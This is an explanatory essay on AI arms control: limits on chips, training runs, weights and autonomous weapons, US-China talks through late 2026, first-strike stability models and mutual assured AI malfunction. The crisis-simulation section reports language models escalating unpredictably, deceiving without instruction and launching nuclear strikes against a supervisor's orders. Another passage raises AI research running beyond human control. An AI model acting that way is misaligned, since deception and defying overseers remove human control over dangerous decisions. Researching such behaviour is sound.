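# AI arms control through limits on production and transfers: strategic stability, proliferation and legitimate competition

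## The proposal and the terms it uses

AI arms control is a proposal for states to agree to limit dangerous military uses of artificial intelligence, as the United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit missiles. One version focuses on production (what companies and armed forces make) and transfer (what they sell, lease, publish or otherwise pass on). Its supporters hope that such limits would keep rivals secure against each other and reduce the spread of the most dangerous capabilities, while allowing ordinary trade, research and lawful military modernisation to continue. Much of the difficulty arises because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses.

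No such agreement exists as of December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The members of a UN weapons convention have set 2028 as the date for an accord on autonomous weapons but have not decided whether it will be binding.

### Arms control and its kinds

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre define arms control as agreements by which states "control the research, development, production, fielding, or employment of certain weapons". They extend the definition to the features and applications of weapons and to the systems that deliver them. The extension matters for AI because nobody can sensibly ban the whole technology. They compare a "No AI" rule to nineteenth-century governments declaring "No industrialization". States of that period tried to restrict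 particular products of industry, such as submarines and poison gas, and a rule on AI would likewise have to name a particular application.

Their list of stages omits transfer, yet they count the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement through which governments restrict exports of certain missiles, among the successes of arms control. They also count unwritten restraint. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow both held back from deploying anti-satellite weapons, though no formal agreement required it. A definition that covers these cases is agreed or tacit restraint between states on developing, producing, holding, transferring or using weapons.

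Such restraint takes several forms. In a non-proliferation agreement, states try to keep the underlying technology from those who lack it; the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model. In a ban, they give up a weapon altogether but keep the science and industry behind it, as the parties to the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. Numerical limits allow production up to a ceiling, as did New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. Lonergan, writing for the security-policy site War on the Rocks (2026), takes its expiry as a sign that the great powers have little interest in new treaties. Rules of use restrict what armed forces may do with their weapons in war but don't limit the arsenals themselves. The Hague Convention of 1907, for example, forbade the bombing of undefended cities.

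Some kinds of arms control have worked better than others. In Lamberth and Scharre's reading of the record, complete bans have held better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others, because simple rules help enemies coordinate. The US-Soviet treaties were complex but still worked for long periods, which they attribute to there being only two parties and to the limits applying to peacetime building rather than combat. That is encouraging for anyone who wants production rules between Washington and Beijing. Lamberth and Scharre are much less encouraging about non-proliferation, because they think AI is too diffuse for a regime that would "bottle up" the technology to succeed. This seems right about AI in general, but it is less obviously right about each of the inputs to an AI system, which differ a great deal in how easily they spread.

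### What an agreement could cover

The chain begins with chips and data centres. An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many simple calculations at once. Developers install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings that supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. The processing power they provide is called compute. Chips are physical goods, so an inspector can count them and a customs officer can stop them. Compute crosses borders more easily, because a firm that cannot import the best chips can rent time on them in a third country. The US Commerce Department's latest restrictions, issued on 16 November 2026, therefore cover overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

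Developers use this compute for training runs, the computations that produce a model from data. The developer feeds text, images or other material through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Training the largest models uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. States could forbid runs above a certain amount of computation (a compute threshold), or require developers to report them. However, an inspector who arrives after a run has ended must rely on records.

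Training produces a file containing the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and developers of open-weight models publish their weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them. Weights come closer than anything else in the chain to Lamberth and Scharre's picture of a technology that no one can contain, but only once the weights are outside the developer's control.

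The last category is finished AI-enabled weapons, such as drones that find and attack targets without further instruction. Read broadly, it also includes software that recommends targets, sifts intelligence or proposes courses of action to a commander. Two aircraft that look identical may differ only in their code, so a rule about autonomy is hard to check from outside. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating what an observer can see, such as size, weight and payload. They also point to the protocol on blinding lasers, which has held so far and prohibits weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whatever the laser's power. By contrast, a ban based on a technical detail failed in the First World War. States had outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles, and at Ypres the German army released chlorine from canisters.

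A production rule limits what someone makes or requires them to report it, and a transfer rule limits what someone passes to others or requires them to get a license for it. The two kinds of rule apply differently to the four objects.

| Object | Possible production rule | Possible transfer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Declare or cap the number made or installed | License sales, leases and remote rental |
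| Training runs | Report, monitor or forbid runs above a threshold | License training on behalf of foreign clients |
| Model weights | None apart from rules on the run that creates them | Restrict publication and sale; require protection against theft |
| Finished weapons | Ban a type or cap its numbers | License or forbid arms exports |

Rules on chips take effect before anyone has the capability in question, but nearly all the activity they affect is civilian. Restricting finished weapons instead would mainly affect armed forces and arms makers, but by that stage the model inside the weapon already exists and someone can put it in another.

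### Kissinger and Allison's comparison with nuclear weapons

Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, applied the idea to the United States and China. Henry Kissinger had helped to negotiate the first US-Soviet limits on nuclear arms under President Nixon. Graham Allison is a political scientist at Harvard. They began with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union found shared interests in the middle of an arms race. The two superpowers agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, stopped nuclear tests in the atmosphere, limited missile defences in 1972, and worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons.

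In 1946 the United States proposed to hand its atomic weapons to a UN authority that would be their sole owner, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, refused. Kissinger and Allison compared several current ideas to this plan, including Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause in AI development and Gary Marcus's for a global governing body. They wrote that all of these would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty, and that no great power had ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. They proposed starting with a private conversation between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping and an advisory group of scientists from both countries. Formal negotiations and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would come later. They thought the moment was favourable because only two countries could train the most sophisticated models.

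The essay also lists three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, and they have aged unevenly.

Private companies still develop AI in 2026, unlike the atomic bomb, which governments developed, but the US government now claims a larger say in what the companies do. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump saying that he will not allow American firms to build data centres outside the United States. Any agreement would still require governments to control work that mostly happens in firms.

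Inspectors cannot count model weights or research ideas as they counted missiles, but they can count some of the hardware AI depends on. Kissinger and Allison named "mass computing capacity" as a requirement for training the best models, and that capacity consists of chips and buildings. Lamberth and Scharre therefore list limits on computing hardware among the possible means of verification. The essay does not explain how far hardware can serve as a proxy for the software that runs on it.

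The claim that AI advances and spreads too fast for lengthy negotiations has held up best of the three. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts in 2023 expected to happen within five years. The parties to the UN weapons convention now hope to have an accord by 2028, when those five years end. Lonergan adds that this speed also makes governments less willing to negotiate, because a government that cannot tell how useful AI will be to its armed forces will hesitate to accept any limit.

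### The argument in six premises

Set out step by step, the case for rules on production and transfer runs as follows.

1. Unrestrained rivalry in AI weakens strategic stability, the condition in which no major power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build up its forces.
2. Proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to states or groups that did not have them, adds danger of its own.
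3. Rules on production and transfer can limit both the rivalry and the spread.
4. Such rules can leave legitimate competition free, that is, the commercial, scientific and lawful military rivalry that no one means to stop.
5. States can check compliance at a bearable cost in secrecy.
6. Rivals do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it.

If all six are true, states have good reason to negotiate. If one is false, the argument may still hold, but it supports a different policy. For example, if rivalry between the great powers is dangerous but further spread is not, Washington and Beijing need a bargain about their own programmes and can leave transfers alone. If only further spread is dangerous, the sensible policy looks more like a suppliers' club, in which the two leading producers keep competing but jointly withhold certain goods from everyone else.

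Lamberth and Scharre divide the conditions for arms control into desirability and feasibility, and the premises mostly fit these categories. The first two concern why states would want rules, and the next three concern whether rules could work. The last premise is included because danger alone has never been enough to make states accept limits. States have largely renounced chemical weapons but kept nuclear weapons, which are far more terrible, because nuclear weapons are worth so much more to the states that hold them. If AI turns out to be militarily decisive, governments would still refuse limits even if the first premise were true.

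The third and fourth premises are also in tension. A broader rule on chips or training runs restrains more of the rivalry but also affects more hospitals, carmakers and universities. The fifth premise has an inherent difficulty, because the openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike, a point Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

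Opponents of the proposal who prefer to deny technology to rivals mainly doubt that the leading state gains by binding itself. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for Washington on these talks, has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Governments that are behind worry instead that rules that sound equal would lock in their disadvantage. Chinese state media already make this complaint about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. A state with fewer advanced chips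 could object on similar grounds to a common ceiling on compute or a freeze at present levels.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

A meeting of US and Chinese officials on AI in Geneva in 2024 produced no results. Later that year, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment is narrow and has no means of verification, but it remains the clearest restraint on a military use of AI that both governments have publicly acknowledged.

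The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry later confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). The leaders also adopted the phrase "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and concluded that they meant different things by it. Analysts at Fudan University, citing a Reuters report, noted that trade negotiators had taken over most of the coordination, and expected the agenda to lean towards export controls and the governance of models.

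Before Xi came to the White House in late September, US officials had proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. According to the American account, the summit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits, work together to prevent misuse, and keep AI under human control. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

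By 10 November the plans were slightly more specific. Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the aim was to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Bessent said the next day that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he gave a narrower rule, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first rule would prevent a ship's defences from firing on an incoming missile by themselves, while the second would not affect most of the drones on present battlefields. KJZZ reported that Trump announced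 "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control. The account does not mention military decisions, but it does mention an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship of "strategic stability". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

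On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The understanding also did not loosen American limits on chips. The H200, a second-tier product, remains the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can obtain under licence. Cui Fan, a Beijing economist interviewed by the Global Times, thinks that Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, and Bessent's remarks fit that description well.

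United Nations discussions focus on finished weapons. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and already includes a protocol on blinding lasers, held its Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres urged members to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Instead, on 21 November, they agreed to work towards an accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

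Nearly 100 states had wanted a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection would have been enough to block it. The chairman, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, called the mandate a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch saw only delay. Both have a point. The members now have a date and the task of sorting autonomous weapons into those that humanitarian law should forbid and those that states may keep under regulation, but the states with the most to give up have made no commitments.

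Support looks broader in the General Assembly, where a majority suffices. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts most of the world's governments as supporters, but such resolutions are not binding. The Assembly has also taken up military AI more broadly, beginning with a December 2024 resolution that asked governments for their views on its consequences for peace and security. No government has accepted an international limit on chips, training runs or model weights in either the UN talks or the US-Chinese ones.

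### Confidence-building measures and arms control

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures rather than a first instalment of AI arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions, so that they do not stumble into a war neither wants. The dialogue and the incident channel would not restrain American or Chinese innovation or change the balance of AI power, and they include no verification or enforcement.

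The model is again the Cold War. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and US officials used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two governments agreed on rules for avoiding incidents between their navies at sea. These arrangements did not remove any warheads, but they could be expanded. The hotline led to permanent risk-reduction centres in 1987, whose remit the two governments extended to cyber crises in 2013. In October 2016 President Barack Obama used the link to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

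Because such measures are voluntary, a government can drop them with few consequences. In 2023, the year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. Lonergan also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. They are still modestly useful because they establish what normal behaviour looks like, so a departure from it may serve as a warning.

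Her classification of the September steps seems correct, but some of her reasons are stronger than others. Many agreements that everyone calls arms control, including the bans on cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines, have no formal inspections, and Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status makes little difference to whether restraint lasts. The decisive reason is that the dialogue and the channel do not limit what a state can build, train, sell or deploy.

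By that test, the Shenzhen understanding is harder to judge than the agreements Lonergan was writing about. If Bessent described it accurately, the two leaders accepted a restriction on how their forces may use AI. Restrictions on use are one of the oldest kinds of arms control, and they count even without a treaty or inspections. But both governments have to agree to them, and Xi's published remarks contain only the general principle of human control. Until Beijing confirms the military part, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is the only restriction of this kind that both governments have endorsed.

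## Strategic stability and how AI could weaken it

The first premise is that unrestrained rivalry in AI weakens strategic stability, a term from the nuclear strategy of about 1960. American strategists wanted to know how two countries could stumble into a nuclear war that neither wanted. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued that enemies share an interest in making war less likely, limiting its violence if it comes, and spending less on preparing for it. Later writers distinguished two kinds of stability.

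### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first when war seems near. Schelling illustrated this with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither man wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to. Between nuclear powers, the main protection against this is a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after an attack. If enough weapons will survive, shooting first gains little, and each side has less reason to expect the other to try it. Fujimoto and Benz recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that the United States first tried to preserve its numerical lead over the Soviet Union. It adopted mutual assured destruction, a policy based on this idea, only after that lead had mostly disappeared in the early 1960s.

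Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build more or faster in peacetime. The usual source of instability is the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978: the steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe, and they respond. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) finds a security dilemma in military AI but no arms race. It uses a definition under which military spending grows by more than 10 per cent a year in an arms race, compared with a normal 4 or 5 per cent. The US military spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. That was too little to drive total spending, though the figure is old and does not show how fast AI spending was growing.

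A change that improves one kind of stability can weaken the other. A state that replaces vulnerable missile silos with submarines may alarm its rival into building more weapons, yet both sides will be calmer in a crisis.

Strategic stability also differs from peace. The relationship between two states at peace can still be highly unstable if each keeps its missiles in the open, within a few minutes' flight of the other's. Stability does not require equal forces (parity) either. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with America's but is very dangerous to invade because it has nuclear weapons. Deterrence, or convincing an adversary that an attack would do it more harm than good, is closer to stability, but the two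 can conflict. A government that promised to launch everything at the first radar warning might deter a deliberate attack very well and still start a war because its radar malfunctioned.

### When striking first looks cheaper than waiting

Suppose a government thinks its rival is about to attack with probability p. If it strikes first, it loses L1, mostly through retaliation by the weapons its strike missed. If it waits, it loses L2 if the rival attacks and nothing if the rival doesn't. The expected loss from waiting is therefore p × L2, so striking first has the lower expected loss when p is greater than L1/L2.

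Let L1 be 60 and L2 be 100. All numbers in this calculation and its later variants are illustrative. The government strikes only if it thinks the chance of attack is above 0.6. Suppose AI then helps it track the rival's missiles, so that fewer would survive to retaliate and L1 falls to 20. The trigger falls to 0.2. The rival's intentions have not changed, but the government would now strike if it thought the chance of attack was one in four, which would previously have been far too low.

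One side's improvement also changes the rival's calculation. The rival stands to lose more of its forces if it waits, so its L2 might rise from 100 to 120, which would lower its trigger from 0.6 to 0.5. Each government can see that the other has become quicker to attack and will raise its estimate of p.

Real leaders do not think in terms of such probabilities, and the model leaves out the moral and political consequences of starting a nuclear war unless they are included in L1. It also assumes that a state loses nothing by waiting, which is false if the rival is growing steadily stronger.

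### Finding hidden nuclear forces

Second-strike forces survive mainly by hiding, either in submarines or on mobile launchers on land. AI could help find them by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals faster than human analysts can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a far more capable AI might expose both the submarines and the mobile launchers.

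Fearon thinks a disarming strike would remain out of reach. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment, and nobody can rehearse that under real conditions. If the strike depended on 200 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of working, it would have about a 13% chance of success. The defender can also make the strike harder by using decoys or moving its forces at random. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, Fearon adds, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. He draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining data from many sensors may be computationally intractable for any machine.

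These are good reasons to doubt a clean disarming strike, but the trigger can fall even if an attacker can't carry one out. Suppose the tracking system works 7 times in 10, leaving L1 at 20, and fails the other 3 times, leaving L1 at 100. The expected L1 is then 44, and the trigger falls from 0.6 to 0.44. Fearon accepts that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect, but still considers a premeditated attack unlikely. He worries more about two governments in an intense crisis, each afraid that the other will strike first.

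The evidence for an effect on arms racing is better. Russian worries about American missile defence, and about the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, appear to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Missile defence also makes better tracking more threatening, because a shield that could never stop a full salvo might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. President Trump announced a much larger American shield, the Golden Dome, in January 2025. So AI could start a costly round of countermeasures well before it could find every submarine, and some of those countermeasures, such as hiding warheads near an enemy's cities, would themselves be dangerous. Both sides of the debate over whether AI can find well-hidden forces at all argue from physics and organisation, and neither has test data.

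### Cyber operations against nuclear command

A state might prevent a rival from retaliating, without finding its weapons, by attacking the network that carries warnings and launch orders (nuclear command, control and communications). Fearon proposes separating this network more strictly from others and protecting radio orders with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He adds that an outage would be temporary, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered.

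His argument is persuasive about a complete disarming attack but less reassuring about accidents, because isolated networks have been breached before. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached machines with no internet connection. Fearon also argues that a commander who suspects an enemy has penetrated his systems will have less confidence in any complicated plan, including a plan to attack. If both sides are equally exposed, cyber weapons could therefore make war slightly less likely. That would not help if only one side had an AI that could find and fix every vulnerability in its own systems while creating vulnerabilities in the other's.

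The more immediate danger is that the victim of an intrusion cannot tell what the intruder intends. The same access can support spying, preparation for war or an attack already under way. A government that sees its command network failing may conclude that it has to use its missiles before it loses them.

In September 2026, two scholars in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed limits on military AI, which Brookings published together as *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes explicit red lines that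 would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare.

Sisson's rule would leave each state free to attack the other's command network as long as a person gave the order. It guards against malfunctions and runaway software but does little to prevent a deliberate attack. Neither proposal includes a way to check compliance. Even so, both governments could adopt the rule without giving up much, though neither has publicly endorsed it.

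### Shorter decision time

AI could also shorten the time leaders have to think. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes commanders under pressure choosing from a menu of options that an algorithm has generated, with no time to think of others. They may also suffer from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear restraint, but American plans lend his concern some support. The Pentagon's strategy for linking sensors and commanders across all its forces relies on AI to interpret incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz note that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to connect nuclear command to the same system.

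Competition could push this further than anyone would choose. Scharre describes a state that automates more of its operations because it fears that a rival's machines will decide faster, even if they decide badly. He compares the result with high-frequency trading, where programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to sudden market crashes. Stock exchanges responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but armed forces have no regulator to impose such a pause on both sides. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to discuss a military version, automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear use.

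Faster analysis could also give leaders more time, if it identified a false alarm in two minutes instead of ten. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume as Fearon, goes further and argues that mature AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings. In her view, the dangerous phase is the long period before AI matures, when no government knows what its rivals have. Her argument has some merit, but the benefit depends on leaders using the extra minutes to deliberate. If they expect the enemy to act faster too, they may instead issue their own orders sooner.

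Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, describes a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) likewise calls humans the most essential element of nuclear command. But RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* observes that the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi does not cover AI in the warning and communication systems, which shape what the person deciding on a launch sees.

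The evidence here is indirect and comes from plans, psychology and an analogy with finance. Armed forces also adopt technology slowly. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of invention, and that an agreement reached now could cover capabilities that will keep changing for years. If so, governments have more time to set rules for nuclear command than the speed of AI research suggests.

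### Ambiguous autonomous actions

An autonomous system may do something its own government did not order and another government cannot interpret. Jiang imagines defensive software that responds automatically to suspicious activity on a network. Another country reads the response as an attack and retaliates before either side has worked out what happened.

Accidents with new weapons are common enough to make this a real possibility. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. Machine learning systems fail in new ways, and a government that thinks it is in a race has a reason to cut the tests that would find these failures.

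It is much less clear that accidents start wars. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume, thinks there is strong historical evidence that they do not. In his view, leaders decide to fight, and an incident gives them at most an occasion to do so. To start a war, an AI accident would probably have to happen when both governments already expected one. It would then affect the probability p by making an attack look as if it had begun.

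The closest thing to a real case is the war between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could strike sites connected with nuclear weapons and provoke nuclear retaliation, and writes that India launched such an attack. Perry World House describes Indian airstrikes deep inside Pakistan without mentioning AI, so the role of autonomy is uncertain. The war ended within days, and neither side used nuclear weapons. But one nuclear power did bomb deep inside another's territory, which is worrying whether or not AI was involved.

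Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government can tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has doubts about the existing crisis line. Chinese officials refused to take American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, and she thinks nobody in the Chinese system will talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An exchange between machines could be over in minutes. The incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 will be of little use then unless Beijing lets someone answer it without waiting for instructions.

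As Udinmwen notes, Jiang's request for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" addresses a question that the Shenzhen understanding left open. The two countries might disagree, for example, about whether an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute is exercising human control.

### Crisis simulations with language models

Some researchers have tested how AI behaves in a crisis by putting language models in charge of imaginary countries. Fujimoto and Benz summarise two of these experiments. In the first, Rivera and colleagues (2024) used five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat. Each model made military or foreign-policy decisions for its country, choosing among actions such as sending messages, negotiating trade agreements, launching cyberattacks and using nuclear weapons. Another model generated the consequences, accounting for differences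 in power such as which countries had nuclear arms. Some scenarios involved an invasion or a cyberattack.

All five models showed statistically significant escalation early in the simulations, sometimes suddenly and in ways hard to predict. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most models produced rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation.

Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results with 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, o1 and Qwen2.5. Even those with stronger reasoning took catastrophic actions and used deception without being told to, and some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

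These experiments provide little evidence of how likely a real war is. The models faced no real consequences and may have responded as if writing fiction, in which crises tend to escalate. A count of nuclear launches is also hard to interpret unless human officials play the same game for comparison. The models are several generations old by late 2026, so the results may not apply to current models. No government is known to have given a language model the authority these models had in the experiments.

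The rare outliers are still a reason for caution, because a model that is sensible in most runs may give a disastrous recommendation during a crisis, when the officer reading it has the least time to object. Before using such a model as an adviser, an armed force would need to test it repeatedly against human officers, specifically for that role.

### Fear that a rival's lead will become permanent

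A government might also attack because it expects to be helpless later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one state's ability to use AI to get its way in every area and to keep that position indefinitely. Whether this is technically possible remains deeply uncertain. But other governments may fear that the United States would use such an advantage to threaten their survival, and the paper warns that this fear could tempt them into preventive conflict.

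The first-strike condition changes here because a state that waits now loses something even if its rival never attacks. Call this loss W, and suppose that a strike would remove the rival's lead. The state now strikes once p is greater than (L1 − W)/(L2 − W). With L1 at 60, L2 at 100 and W at 40, the trigger falls from 0.6 to about 0.33. The trigger reaches zero when W is 60, and above that the state attacks even if it is sure that its rival has no plans to do so. Fear of a permanent lead can therefore cause a war even when no missile is vulnerable to attack.

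*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. In its model of a nuclear standoff, an attacker disarms its enemy with probability π and otherwise suffers destruction D, paying a cost I in either case. Attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 100 and I at 5, the prize has to exceed 110 if π is 0.5, but 950 if π is 0.1. By lowering π, a credible second strike makes almost any prize too small to justify an attack. The paper finds no such deterrent in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most tasks, because it assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely, leaving nobody to retaliate.

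Fearon rejects that assumption. If the loser still has nuclear missiles that the winner cannot find or intercept, it can destroy the winner's cities, even if the winner has better factories or drones. His position seems better supported, since it needs only that hiding and deception keep working, while the opposing view needs a breakthrough in several military fields at once.

However, Mueller stresses that leaders may attack because they believe a rival is about to achieve an unbeatable lead, whether or not it is. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that chose a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He also suggests that China might not react this way, because it could let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would only destroy what China hoped to copy.

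Such fears are most dangerous during a crisis that has already begun for other reasons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI programme to stop it from taking the lead, so the evidence is limited to theory and older cases involving other weapons.

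### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose using states' fear of a rival's lead to restrain the pursuit of AI dominance. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance has its project sabotaged by rivals. They can start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Because every state expects this, none makes the attempt. The paper presents MAIM as the situation states will end up in by default, and its recommendations are meant to make that situation safer.

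In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They think this could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, or end with nobody in control. They also explain that sabotage is feasible because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the chip supply chain is fragile.

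The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited because under mutual assured destruction a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM it acts before a rival has the capability it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison is apt but not encouraging, since Perry World House judges that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and make Tehran negotiate the programme away have not succeeded so far.

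Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, as well as David Abecassis, object that the threat of sabotage may not deter. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that tries would also have to spend heavily on protection, and that by ignoring warnings it would reveal its hostile intentions and justify stronger action. That is a fair answer, but it means that the deterrent comes from the threat of something worse than sabotage. The more MAIM relies on that threat, the closer it comes to an ordinary threat of war.

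States may also fail to see the danger in time. MIRI, a research institute that wants a halt to frontier AI development, points out in *Refining MAIM* that MAIM depends on there being some level of progress that rivals can monitor and interrupt before it is too late. Abecassis thinks that a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that transparency measures would let states set an earlier threshold if necessary. They also say, correctly, that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence. But it is a bigger problem for MAIM than for most policies, because a state that misjudges its rival's progress will either sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

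In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead. They also doubt that MAIM would be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, in part because a state might not know who had sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM does not depend on this knowledge, since the risk of losing a project deters a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. They are right about a state that is racing, but anonymity makes things worse for a state that is sabotaged. Mueller observes that threats of retaliation work poorly against an attacker who expects to stay hidden, so little would discourage sabotage of projects that threatened nobody.

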